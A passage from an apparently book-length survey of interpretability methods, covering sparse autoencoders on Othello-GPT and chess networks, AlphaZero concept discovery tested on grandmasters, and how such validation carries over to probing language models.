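In most of the checks described so far, a researcher first chose what to look for, such as king safety or the disc on D4. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces thousands of unlabeled features, and someone has to find out what each one means, if anything. In a board game, a program can compare every feature with the exact position.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

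An SAE takes a network's activations x at one layer and computes a value f for each feature in its dictionary. This value is a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset, with negative results replaced by zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d, each of length 1:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant. Dictionaries usually have many more features than the layer has activations, because networks may store extra features along overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Training minimizes

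‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the size of the reconstruction error. The second penalizes large values so that most features are zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. One is 1 when the player to move has a knight on f3, and the other is 1 when that player has a pawn on e4. An SAE could learn one feature for the knight and one for the pawn, or it could learn these three:

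| Position | Pieces present | Activations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knight and pawn | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Knight and pawn | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Knight | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Pawn | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both versions reconstruct all four positions perfectly. The feature values sum to an average of 1.5 per position with two features and 1.21 with three. Training favors the three-feature version because its sum is lower, even though the network stores the knight and the pawn separately.

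It also does better on the usual scores: the reconstruction error, the average number of active features (1.5 against 1 here), and the "loss recovered" (how well the network still predicts when the reconstruction replaces its activations). None of these depends on what the features mean. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

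### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, scored SAEs against lists of properties that a program can check. One chess list has 768 entries such as "a knight on f3", one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. Another covers 14 concepts such as forks and pins. The Othello list has 128 entries, one for each colour on each tile. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, on the sixth layer of Othello-GPT and of a chess language model with the same design.

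They count a feature as on when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, and compare it with a property using

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

**Coverage** is the best F1 score that any single feature achieves for each property, averaged over the list. In the example, the knight is present in positions 1, 2 and 3. Feature A has two hits and one miss, so its F1 score is 4/5 = 0.8. Feature B has one hit and two misses, for a score of 0.5, and feature C scores 0. The best score for the knight is therefore 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the pawn, so coverage is 0.8.

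**Board reconstruction** measures how well the features together predict the board. For each feature, the researchers use 1,000 games to find every property that is present at least 95% of the time the feature is on. On another 1,000 games, they predict a property whenever any of its features is on, calculate an F1 score for each board and average the scores. In the example, A indicates both pieces, B the knight and C the pawn. Together they predict all four boards correctly, so reconstruction is 1.

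If C were also on in position 3, the pawn would be present in only half the positions where C is on, so C would no longer count. The reconstruction of position 4 would then be empty, and the score would drop to 0.75. Coverage would still be 0.8.

### What the scores showed

The table gives the best scores that Karvonen and colleagues report for the pieces on the board.

| Score | Linear probe | SAE, trained network | SAE, untrained network |
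|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The SAEs recovered much of the board without labels, and the results for untrained networks show that this came from what the networks had learned. Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many features stand for combinations, such as a pawn on e4 with a knight on f3. The SAEs scored lower than the linear probes, which suggests that they lose some of the information, although the probes had the advantage of being trained on the labels.

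The exact figures are less certain. An appendix gives 0.41 and 0.67 for chess, apparently for the same measurement. *From States to Dynamics* points out that the published code for Othello coverage divides by 192 properties but scores only 128, because it leaves out empty tiles, so the highest possible result is 0.667. If the researchers calculated the 0.52 this way, the average over the properties they scored is about 0.78.

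They also excluded pieces still on their starting squares. The first layer of the chess model contains very little information about the board, and an SAE on that layer scored 0.01 for reconstruction. It scored 0.52 when those pieces were included, because early in a game the move number alone is enough to guess much of the board.

The same problem affects some of the chess concepts. The table shows coverage for seven of them, with the F1 score of a linear probe for comparison.

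| Concept | Linear probe | SAE, trained network | SAE, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Has a bishop pair | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The F1 score of 0.96 for having a queen is hardly better than the 0.93 on an untrained network. It is easy to get a high F1 score for a common property. If a player has a queen in 80% of positions, a feature that is always on scores 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89. The score for en passant, a rare pawn capture that is legal for only one move, is much better evidence that the SAE found something the network had learned.

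### p-annealing

The penalty on feature values also makes active features smaller than they should be for an accurate reconstruction, because shrinking a value from 4 to 3 lowers the penalty as much as shrinking one from 1 to 0. Ideally, the penalty would just count active features, but training can't minimize a count directly.

Karvonen and colleagues proposed p-annealing, which replaces the penalty with Σ fᵢᵖ. It starts with p = 1, the ordinary penalty, and gradually lowers p to 0.2. At p = 0.2, shrinking a value from 4 to 3 lowers the penalty only from 1.32 to 1.25, while removing a feature with a value of 1 lowers it by 1. Starting with a low p made training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

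SAEs trained with p-annealing did about as well on the older scores as Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is on and how large its value is. Gated SAEs need 50% more computation each time they run. The paper reports that the board-based scores show clear improvements from p-annealing that don't appear in the older scores, although elsewhere it describes the two methods' coverage as comparable. P-annealing's advantage over ordinary SAEs is clearer, since it improved both coverage and the older scores.

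Dictionaries with 8,192 features also scored higher than those with 4,096 on the new metrics, but about the same on the older ones. The researchers had expected larger dictionaries to be better and took this as support for their metrics. However, coverage uses the best feature for each property, so a larger dictionary also has more chances to match a property by luck. Comparing both sizes on untrained networks would show how much this affects the scores.

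### Features that seem to detect check

Thirty features in one of the chess SAEs identified check perfectly by these measures. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, a five-day project by Kutasov and Steinberg, examined them. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, so the network's input already shows when there is a check. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign, the 30 features almost never turned on.

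The network can detect check without the check sign. Given a game up to the point where the sign belongs, it predicted the sign about 97% of the time. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign and let the game continue, the probability of a legal move fell from almost 100% to about 60%. They had expected a larger drop if the network had lost all information about the check. The 30 features therefore seem to track the written sign, while other activations carry some information about the attack on the king. Deleting the sign also makes the text unlike normal games, which may have disrupted the network in other ways.

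The untrained network's score of 0.13 did not reveal this problem. A baseline that uses simple inputs would have, because a program that looks for the plus sign scores 1.00, and no feature can score higher.

These features still affect the output. Setting all 30 features to 30% of their maximum values made the network much more likely to begin a king move, even when the king was not in check. It also raised the probability of characters that cannot occur at that point in the notation. Almost half of the features in this SAE were active mainly in one part of the notation, such as after a full stop, so some of the 30 probably serve other purposes too.

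### Nine of 180 board features

An independent experiment in 2024 was much less encouraging for Othello. The researchers trained their own Othello-GPT and an SAE with 1,024 features. Linear probes scored above 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5, on 180 of the 192 combinations of a tile and its contents (empty, mine or yours). Only nine of those 180 had a single SAE feature that also scored above 0.9, and all nine were for empty tiles. Changing the SAE's design and using earlier layers raised the count to 33.

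The network in this experiment was weaker than the original and predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, but another group found very similar results on the original network. The finding is also compatible with high board reconstruction, because the test behind it, like coverage, requires one feature to classify a tile by itself. For example, one feature was most active when F2, F3, F4, F5 and F6 were all white. It would miss most boards with a white disc on F4, but it is informative about that tile whenever it is strongly active.

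One objection to the experiment is that the network's own features may represent "this move is legal" rather than "this square is mine". Othello-GPT is trained only to predict legal moves, and its last layers may need little information beyond which moves are legal. Some of the SAE's features did seem to detect legal moves. On inspection, though, several of them were detecting empty tiles, which are often legal moves, so the experiment does not establish that the network's features represent legal moves either.

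The successful edits to Othello-GPT's board show that the network uses the contents of individual tiles, so an SAE without features for them has failed to isolate something the network uses. But the edits don't show that the network has one unit per tile. Even if it does, an SAE may learn features for combinations instead, as the knight and pawn example shows. We therefore can't tell from a low count whether the SAE or the list of properties is at fault.

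### Which list is the right reference?

As with the mine/yours labels, the rules do not determine how a network should encode the board, so even a perfect SAE could have coverage well below 1. The right list of board properties may also differ between layers. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) found that early layers of Othello-GPT capture fixed facts such as the edges of the board, while deeper layers reflect changes to the tiles.

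*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) works in the opposite direction, starting with each feature and looking for a rule that describes it. The thesis uses a six-layer network trained on random games of 6×6 Othello. Zhang used about 700 yes-or-no properties, including tile contents, recent moves and flipped discs, to fit decision trees that predict when a feature is active. The features came from SAEs and from transcoders, which use a similar dictionary to reproduce the calculation inside part of a layer. The table shows the share of features for which a tree reached an F1 score above 0.99.

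| Layer | SAE features | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 58.1% |
| 1 | 28.2% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 1.8% |

Many of the clearest features are also the least surprising. For example, one SAE feature in the first layer is active until someone plays on a certain tile, which you can read directly from the list of moves. In the last layer, most decision trees that fit moderately well are too complicated for a person to understand.

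The F1 scores may also be too high for rare features, because Zhang used balanced samples of active and inactive cases. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of positions, and a rule catches 99% of these but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. The rule would have an F1 score of 0.99 on a balanced sample, but about half of its positive predictions would be wrong in ordinary positions.

For 13% of transcoder features and 20% of SAE features, neither a single tree nor a set of 100 trees reached an F1 score of 0.9. Zhang concludes that the list lacks the right properties. He argues that poor training is not the cause, since the network predicted legal moves almost as well when the reconstructions replaced its own activations. However, an SAE can preserve all the information and still divide it differently than the network does, as in the knight and pawn example. Some of these features may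 have no simple description because they come from the SAE rather than the network.

Zhang also tested whether the network uses the features. In one position, he swapped the values of the features for "the latest move was on tile 32" and "the latest move was on tile 18". The probability of a move that is legal only after a move on tile 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, and the probability of moves legal only after a move on tile 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. The result matches the labels closely, but all six of his experiments used the same game.

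### Comparing good and bad lines in Leela

A list of board properties is of limited use for finding features related to planning. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, instead compared pairs of continuations from the same position in Leela, one optimal and one suboptimal. The SAE has shared features c, which should be the same for both lines, and distinguishing features d, which should not be active for both. Training adds the penalty

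Σ |c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ |d⁺ × d⁻|

where + and − mark the two lines. If a distinguishing feature has values of 2 and 0, it adds nothing to the penalty, but values of 2 and 1 add 2.

As a check, Poupart trained a linear probe to tell from the features whether a line was optimal. Its F1 score was 0.566 with the distinguishing features and 0.537 with the shared ones, though Poupart writes that the shared features did better. Either way, the difference is small, and the probe's predictions of an optimal line were right less than 60% of the time. Poupart also shows features that seem to represent rook threats and piece safety, but these examples were picked by hand, so they are weak evidence that the method finds Leela's plans.

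### The method in 2026

Researchers have continued to use the board-based scores to evaluate newer designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant difference between its own design and four others on the chess model. It suggests that the model may be too small for the comparison, since 150 active features is already a large number for a layer with 512 activations. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses coverage to evaluate a network designed to be interpretable.

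*From States to Dynamics* compared eight SAE designs on Othello-GPT, choosing versions with roughly 180 to 260 active features on average. Their board reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so designs with similar sparsity can differ greatly in how well their features describe the board. The paper also tested whether illegal moves can be detected from how far the activations shift between one move and the next. The detector ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time using the original activations, and about 75% using the best SAE's features. This practical benefit is modest, and it does not depend on a list of board properties.

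Work on stronger chess networks has moved towards transcoders. Lin and colleagues applied them to a recent Leela network, along with a similar method for attention, and wrote a rule to check each of about 20 features. One feature marks enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. The rule was true in 97.0% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in 86.6% of the cases where the rule was true. For a feature that marks threats of immediate checkmate by the enemy queen, these figures were 67.0% and 10.0%. Where features are often inactive even though their rules are true, the researchers attribute this to several features sharing one concept. Three chess players also rated the features' consistency from 1 to 5, giving transcoder features an average of 4.15 and individual neurons 2.05.

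The 20 or so features were selected, so we can't tell from their scores how many of the others have a clear meaning. Monroe and colleagues avoided this problem with a transcoder for Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. They annotated the first 20 features in each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary, and describe the features as highly interpretable. But they based the annotations on the positions where each feature was most active and didn't check them against rules. Researchers could better estimate how many features match their labels by writing rules for a similar sample and testing them on positions where the features are weakly active or off, as well as those where they are strongly active.

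## Validating concepts that no human has named

McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish's formulas to label positions when they probed AlphaZero for known concepts. If AlphaZero has learned a concept that no human has thought of, there is no formula for labeling positions that contain it. People who look at example positions may also see only the familiar concepts that happen to accompany the new one.

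One strong move is not evidence that a program has a concept no human has named, since the program may simply have calculated further than people can. This applies to the move usually cited as a reason to think such concepts exist, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move, AlphaGo's 37th in their second game, was exceptionally strong and surprised both Lee and the commentators.

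Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, checked unnamed concepts by testing whether they help a learner. If a direction in AlphaZero's activations represents a real idea, studying positions that share that idea should help the learner find good moves in new positions of the same kind. They tried this with a weaker network and then with four grandmasters. Few other studies have used superhuman chess programs to teach people, according to *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

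### Finding a direction in AlphaZero's search

Schut and colleagues looked for dynamic concepts, which appear over a sequence of positions and motivate a plan, such as moving the pieces from one side of the board to the other. A static concept, such as having the bishop pair, can be identified from a single position.

They started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the network preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. The differences between them come from what AlphaZero learned late in training.

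The search provides the contrast that labels would normally provide. For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and an inferior line that it visited less often or valued less. They recorded the activations of one layer after each move t, written z⁺ₜ for the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for the inferior one. They then looked for a vector v, one weight per activation, that solves

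minimize Σ |vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. The weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so it must be at least as high all along the chosen line. Minimizing the weights sets most of them to zero. As written, a vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so in practice the two sums have to differ by some minimum amount.

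Suppose a layer has two activations, and their weighted sum must be at least 1 higher on the chosen line than on the inferior line after each move. After one move, the activations are (2, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 1) on the inferior one. After the next, they are (3, 1) and (1, 3). The vector (1, 0) meets this requirement with the smallest weights. Its sums are 2 and 3 on the chosen line and 1 and 1 on the inferior one. The second activation has a weight of 0, so it doesn't affect the sums.

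The researchers added more conditions from inferior lines that branch off later in the chosen line. They reversed the inequality for plans to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

Schut and colleagues applied the method to the last of AlphaZero's 20 main layers and to a layer in the policy head. A few lines of play provide far fewer conditions than the main layer has activations, so some vector will almost always satisfy them all, and finding one is not evidence of a concept. They recognize that many of their candidates are known concepts or apply to only one position, and they rely on later filters to remove these.

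### Trying the method on known concepts

The researchers first checked that the method could recover concepts people had already named. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, lists these concepts as the presence of certain pieces, Stockfish's terms, openings, and themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles. Because these concepts have labels, the conditions can compare positions with a concept to positions without it.

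Schut and colleagues also amplified the vector for a theme in the network's activations and tested how the network then played puzzles on that theme. From the tests on known concepts, they conclude that their method finds high-quality vectors from few examples.

That conclusion applies only partly to unnamed concepts. When a person sorts positions by whether they contain an open file, the two groups differ consistently in that respect. But a good line of play and a bad one differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows which differences matter. The vector found by comparing them could combine several ideas, or capture none that applies to other positions.

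### Teaching a weaker network

To find out whether a candidate concept applies elsewhere, the researchers collected its prototypes, which are other positions where AlphaZero's search satisfies the same conditions. They used some prototypes to teach a weaker student network and kept the rest for testing.

The student was an earlier stage of AlphaZero's own training. Its agreement with the teacher is the share of test positions in which both networks give the same move the highest probability. Schut and colleagues chose the latest stage at which this was below 20%, so that the student knew chess but apparently not the concept. They then trained it to reduce

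Σ π(a) log(π(a) / s(a))

added up over the training prototypes, where π(a) is AlphaZero's probability for move a and s(a) is the student's. The sum is zero when the student copies AlphaZero's probabilities exactly.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers link that figure to the 20% rule for choosing a student, not to how much the students learned. For the concepts they show, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes raised the student's agreement to a level that AlphaZero took 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training to reach. The test positions were new to the student, so it could not have memorized the answers.

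For comparison, other students learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They improved much less on the concept's test positions than the students who had studied its prototypes, and they also improved less on random test positions. If the prototypes taught only one specific idea, they should not prepare students for random positions better than random positions do. The prototypes may be more instructive in general, perhaps because they contain clearer plans. Teaching a student with the prototypes of a different concept would be a better control, because both students would then study equally instructive material.

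A student can also do well on this test by imitating bad moves. It could learn a bad habit from the examples, such as the caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela's late layers, and its agreement with the teacher would still rise. Researchers could show that a concept improves play only if the taught student won more games or chose moves that another engine rates more highly.

### Filtering for novelty

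A teachable concept may still be one that every grandmaster knows. To remove these, Schut and colleagues compared each vector with the activations that AlphaZero's network produces on its own games and on games between grandmasters. They summarized each set of games by k basis vectors, which are independent directions that can be combined to rebuild activations from those games. The novelty score is

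(error using the human games' basis) − (error using AlphaZero's basis)

where each error is the squared distance between v and the closest vector that the basis can build. For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the human games provide only the direction (1, 0) and AlphaZero's games only (0, 1). The closest human vector is (0.6, 0), with an error of 0.8² = 0.64. The closest AlphaZero vector is (0, 0.8), with an error of 0.36. The score is 0.28, so AlphaZero's games express this concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried.

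This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Schut and colleagues chose the two layers because AlphaZero's games produced more independent directions there than human games did (8,269 versus 7,857 in the main layer, and 6,771 versus 6,544 in the policy layer). They take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack. But the differences are only 5% and 3%, and AlphaZero's games might just contain more unusual arrangements of pieces. The researchers reply that the raw inputs show no such difference (728 directions for AlphaZero and 730 for humans). That does not rule out this explanation, because the same pieces on the same squares can combine in more or less varied ways.

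A more basic problem is that both sets of games pass through AlphaZero's network, so the score compares how AlphaZero represents the games rather than what AlphaZero and a grandmaster each know. A grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely get to use it because opponents avoid it.

### The study with four grandmasters

The final test was whether people could learn the concepts. According to the Lichess post, the participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games for the probing study.

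The grandmasters received different concepts, three or four each, with four puzzles per concept. In phase 1, they chose a move in every puzzle and described their thinking. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random and never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

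The version published in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives the scores.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6% |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | |

The changes are in percentage points, and the totals are sums of the rows. The last reported change, 6 points, does not match its row, because going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a rise of 9 points. A rise of 6 points would match 7 of 16.

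All four players improved. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. A standard error measures how far an average might be off by chance, and 0.12 is too small for these results. The 13 changes have to add up to 11 puzzles, and they vary least if five concepts rose by two puzzles, three rose by one, three did not change and two fell by one. Even then, the standard error would be about 0.32.

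If the error were 0.32, a gain of 0.85 would still be significant by the usual standard, but by a smaller margin, and the true error may be larger. A cruder test ignores the size of the changes. If each concept that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. The published version calls the study a proof of concept and says that firm statistical conclusions need a larger study.

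### One concept that improved and two that got worse

On one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the first four, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, let Black attack it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour matters only several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. According to Schut and colleagues, White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

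In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the move useful but the idea behind it "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. A graph they fitted between concept vectors links this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces, both familiar ideas.

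The improvement on this concept could easily be luck. Suppose the grandmasters learned nothing and had a 25% chance of solving each puzzle, which was their average in phase 1. For any one concept, the chance of solving none of four puzzles and then at least two of four is about 8%. With 13 concepts, the chance of this happening at least once is about two-thirds.

It is similarly unclear why scores fell on two of the concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest that puzzles differ in difficulty, that some concepts are harder to teach, and that the players may have been overthinking. The answer key may also have lowered scores. The 2023 version includes a puzzle with a drawn position and many viable moves, so a player could choose a sound move and still be marked wrong. It also reports that a grandmaster disputed AlphaZero's choice to move a pawn to g4.

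### Other explanations for the improvement

The study had no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved because they had seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions and expected the next answers to be strange too. A player who learns to distrust the natural move will match AlphaZero more often without understanding any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players this strong already look for unusual ideas routinely. However, the grandmasters matched only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves at first, so a general hint could have helped them considerably.

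The researchers used random positions as a control for the student network, and they could have used a similar control for the grandmasters. For example, each grandmaster could study AlphaZero's solutions for two concepts and then solve new puzzles for those two and for two others. A general hint would improve scores on all four, while learning a concept would mainly improve scores on the two they studied.

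The puzzles before and after were also different. Random assignment prevents deliberate bias, but with four puzzles per concept, one set can easily be harder than the other. Giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order would cancel out the difference in difficulty, but it would require several players per concept. Schut and colleagues chose to cover more concepts instead, because they could not tell in advance which ones people could learn.

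*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different objection. Strong players often notice a familiar idea in a position but reject it because they miss a critical move later in the line. Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a pawn move before retreating a bishop is a familiar idea. The hard part of that puzzle is seeing that the pawn will decide whether a queen sacrifice works several moves later. AlphaZero may therefore have found the move by calculating better, rather than by using a concept that the grandmaster lacked. Asking players to explain their choice before and after could help distinguish these explanations, since a player who considered the bishop move and rejected it already had the idea.

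### What another engine could add

The concepts, the teaching material and the correct answers all came from AlphaZero. The researchers also used AlphaZero to check the quality of the puzzles and removed positions that endgame tablebases cover, so every answer depends on AlphaZero's evaluation. The grandmasters' scores show that they came to agree with AlphaZero more often. This means they played better only if AlphaZero's moves were better than the ones they would have chosen.

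A long search by Stockfish could help answer this, even though engines make mistakes. For each answer, a researcher could calculate how much worse the player's move is than the best one. If a grandmaster's move gives White an expected score of 61% and AlphaZero's gives 62%, counting the answer as wrong is too harsh. If the players' moves lowered their expected score by an average of 8 percentage points before the lessons and 3 afterwards, they have improved at these positions, whether or not they copied AlphaZero. This measure would also give more information about each of the 103 answers than marking it right or wrong.

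Another option is to accept every correct move, because several defences often work equally well. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) does this for AlphaZero-style networks in Go and Gomoku, using an independent source to obtain the complete set of correct moves.

The main text of the published version reports neither a control group nor scores from another engine. Others can do only part of this checking themselves. The puzzles are available, so anyone can check whether AlphaZero's moves are best and how many puzzles have more than one good answer. They could also test the claim about the queen sacrifice by evaluating the position with the pawn on h6 and then on h7. But the researchers have withheld the grandmasters' individual answers for privacy, so nobody else can regrade them.

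Later work has used an independent engine, though on different concepts. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to explain why one move is better than another by writing short programs that check a position for a property, or "motif". Stockfish 18 supplied the test positions. Some came after the better move and kept its advantage, and others came after a weaker move. A third group, the "nearby negatives", came after the better move but had lost its advantage through a later mistake.

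The nearby negatives exposed many poor explanations. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups in one case but was also true in the third, so it explained little about why the better move was good. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly for explanations and 29.6% when it chose from motifs that it had first developed and tested on 200,000 positions evaluated by an engine.

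Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from the second method in 59.9% of 232 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no preference. Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure an engine's internal reasoning. Their motifs come from language models and have explicit definitions, so the results do not show whether AlphaZero's unnamed concepts are real.

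Nearby negatives could also test those concepts, because the test requires no name or definition. If a vector stands for a sound plan, its reading should be higher in positions where the plan has kept the advantage than in similar positions where Stockfish confirms that a later mistake has lost that advantage. A vector that only reflects where the pieces stand would give similar readings in both. Researchers could run this test on Leela, where Poupart has already looked for dynamic concepts without testing whether anyone could learn them.

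## How much of the procedure works for language models

Schut and colleagues took the answers to their puzzles from AlphaZero, but anyone with the puzzles can check those answers with Stockfish. General language models learn to continue text of every kind, and there is no similar independent check for most of what they write.

The procedure is harder to apply to the claim that a network's activations represent "this user is being deceptive" than to the claim that they represent "a knight on f3". For example, a user might say that she is a nurse and ask what dose of a drug would be dangerous.

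### References and labels

A program can compute the complete state of a chess game, and nobody disputes what it means for a knight to stand on f3. A program can't do the same for the nurse's conversation, because whether she is lying depends on facts that aren't in the transcript. Even with those facts, people could disagree about whether to call her deceptive, since she may really be a nurse but conceal why she is asking. The definition of king safety is also disputable, but Stockfish 8 can apply its own version to any position, and nobody has a comparable formula for deception.

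Researchers can get labels they are sure of by having people or language models play honest and deceptive users. But these labels only describe what each role-player was told to do, and a role-player may leave clues that a real liar would avoid.

Researchers also cannot list everything a language model might represent, as they can list the pieces and squares of a chessboard, so they tend to test features one at a time. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Templeton and colleagues did this for a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was in the input, although similar bridges activated it weakly. The first result concerns misses and the second concerns false alarms, and the F1 score takes both into account in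 chess. But no program can label every passage that refers to the bridge, so the researchers could not count all the errors.

### What the text already gives away

Baselines carry over better to language models because they need neither a complete state nor a list of features. Garg calculated baselines for several published claims about Llama-2, using simple predictors that see only short runs of characters or words. The amount by which a result exceeds its baseline is what the language model adds, from its general knowledge or by computation.

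Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes can read the location of a place, or the date of a person or event, from the model's activations on its name. The name itself can reveal much of this information. For example, the input "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the name of the state. The table shows r² for predictions from the spelling alone and for probes on Llama-2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

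| Target | Spelling alone | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% and 4% |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% and 58% |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% and 86% |
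| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% and 54% |

The claim held for the world and the US, where the probes found much more than can be inferred from the names. It did not hold for New York City, where names often include a borough or a number. The larger model's score there is within the margin of error of the floor, and the smaller model's score is below the floor. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form maps of individual cities, but larger models may just make better use of the clues in the names.

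Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and the results depend on the statements used to fit them. On statements that one number is larger than another, the wording alone predicts the answer with 99% accuracy, so a probe fitted and tested on these statements shows little. Fitting the probe on one subject and testing it on another is a harder test. Probes fitted on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where a predictor based on the wording was 49% accurate. This is good evidence of information about truth that the wording does not supply.

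However, a probe fitted only on "larger than" statements was right on 7% of "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe may have learned to detect whether the first number is larger, which matches truth in the first set of statements and falsehood in the second. The truth claim therefore holds for probes fitted on suitably varied statements, not for every probe that separates true from false in one set.

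The claim about user traits is the closest of these to "this user is being deceptive", and it fared worst. Chen and colleagues fitted probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations, on conversations in which language models played the users. Their best probes were 94–98% accurate, but Garg's predictor reached 92–98% from the wording alone. When Garg fitted the predictor on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 76–90%, so it had partly relied on GPT-3.5's writing style.

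Garg points out that this does not show the model fails to represent its user. The role-players had instructions to display the trait, which left the probes almost no headroom. Staged conversations with deceptive users would have the same problem. A better test would use pairs of conversations in which the user makes the same statement, but earlier facts make it true in one and false in the other.

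### Above, below and to the left

High probe accuracy is also weak evidence in a study of spatial relations. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Llama-3.2 short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", covering 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly, but a program could do the same by searching the text for words such as "above".

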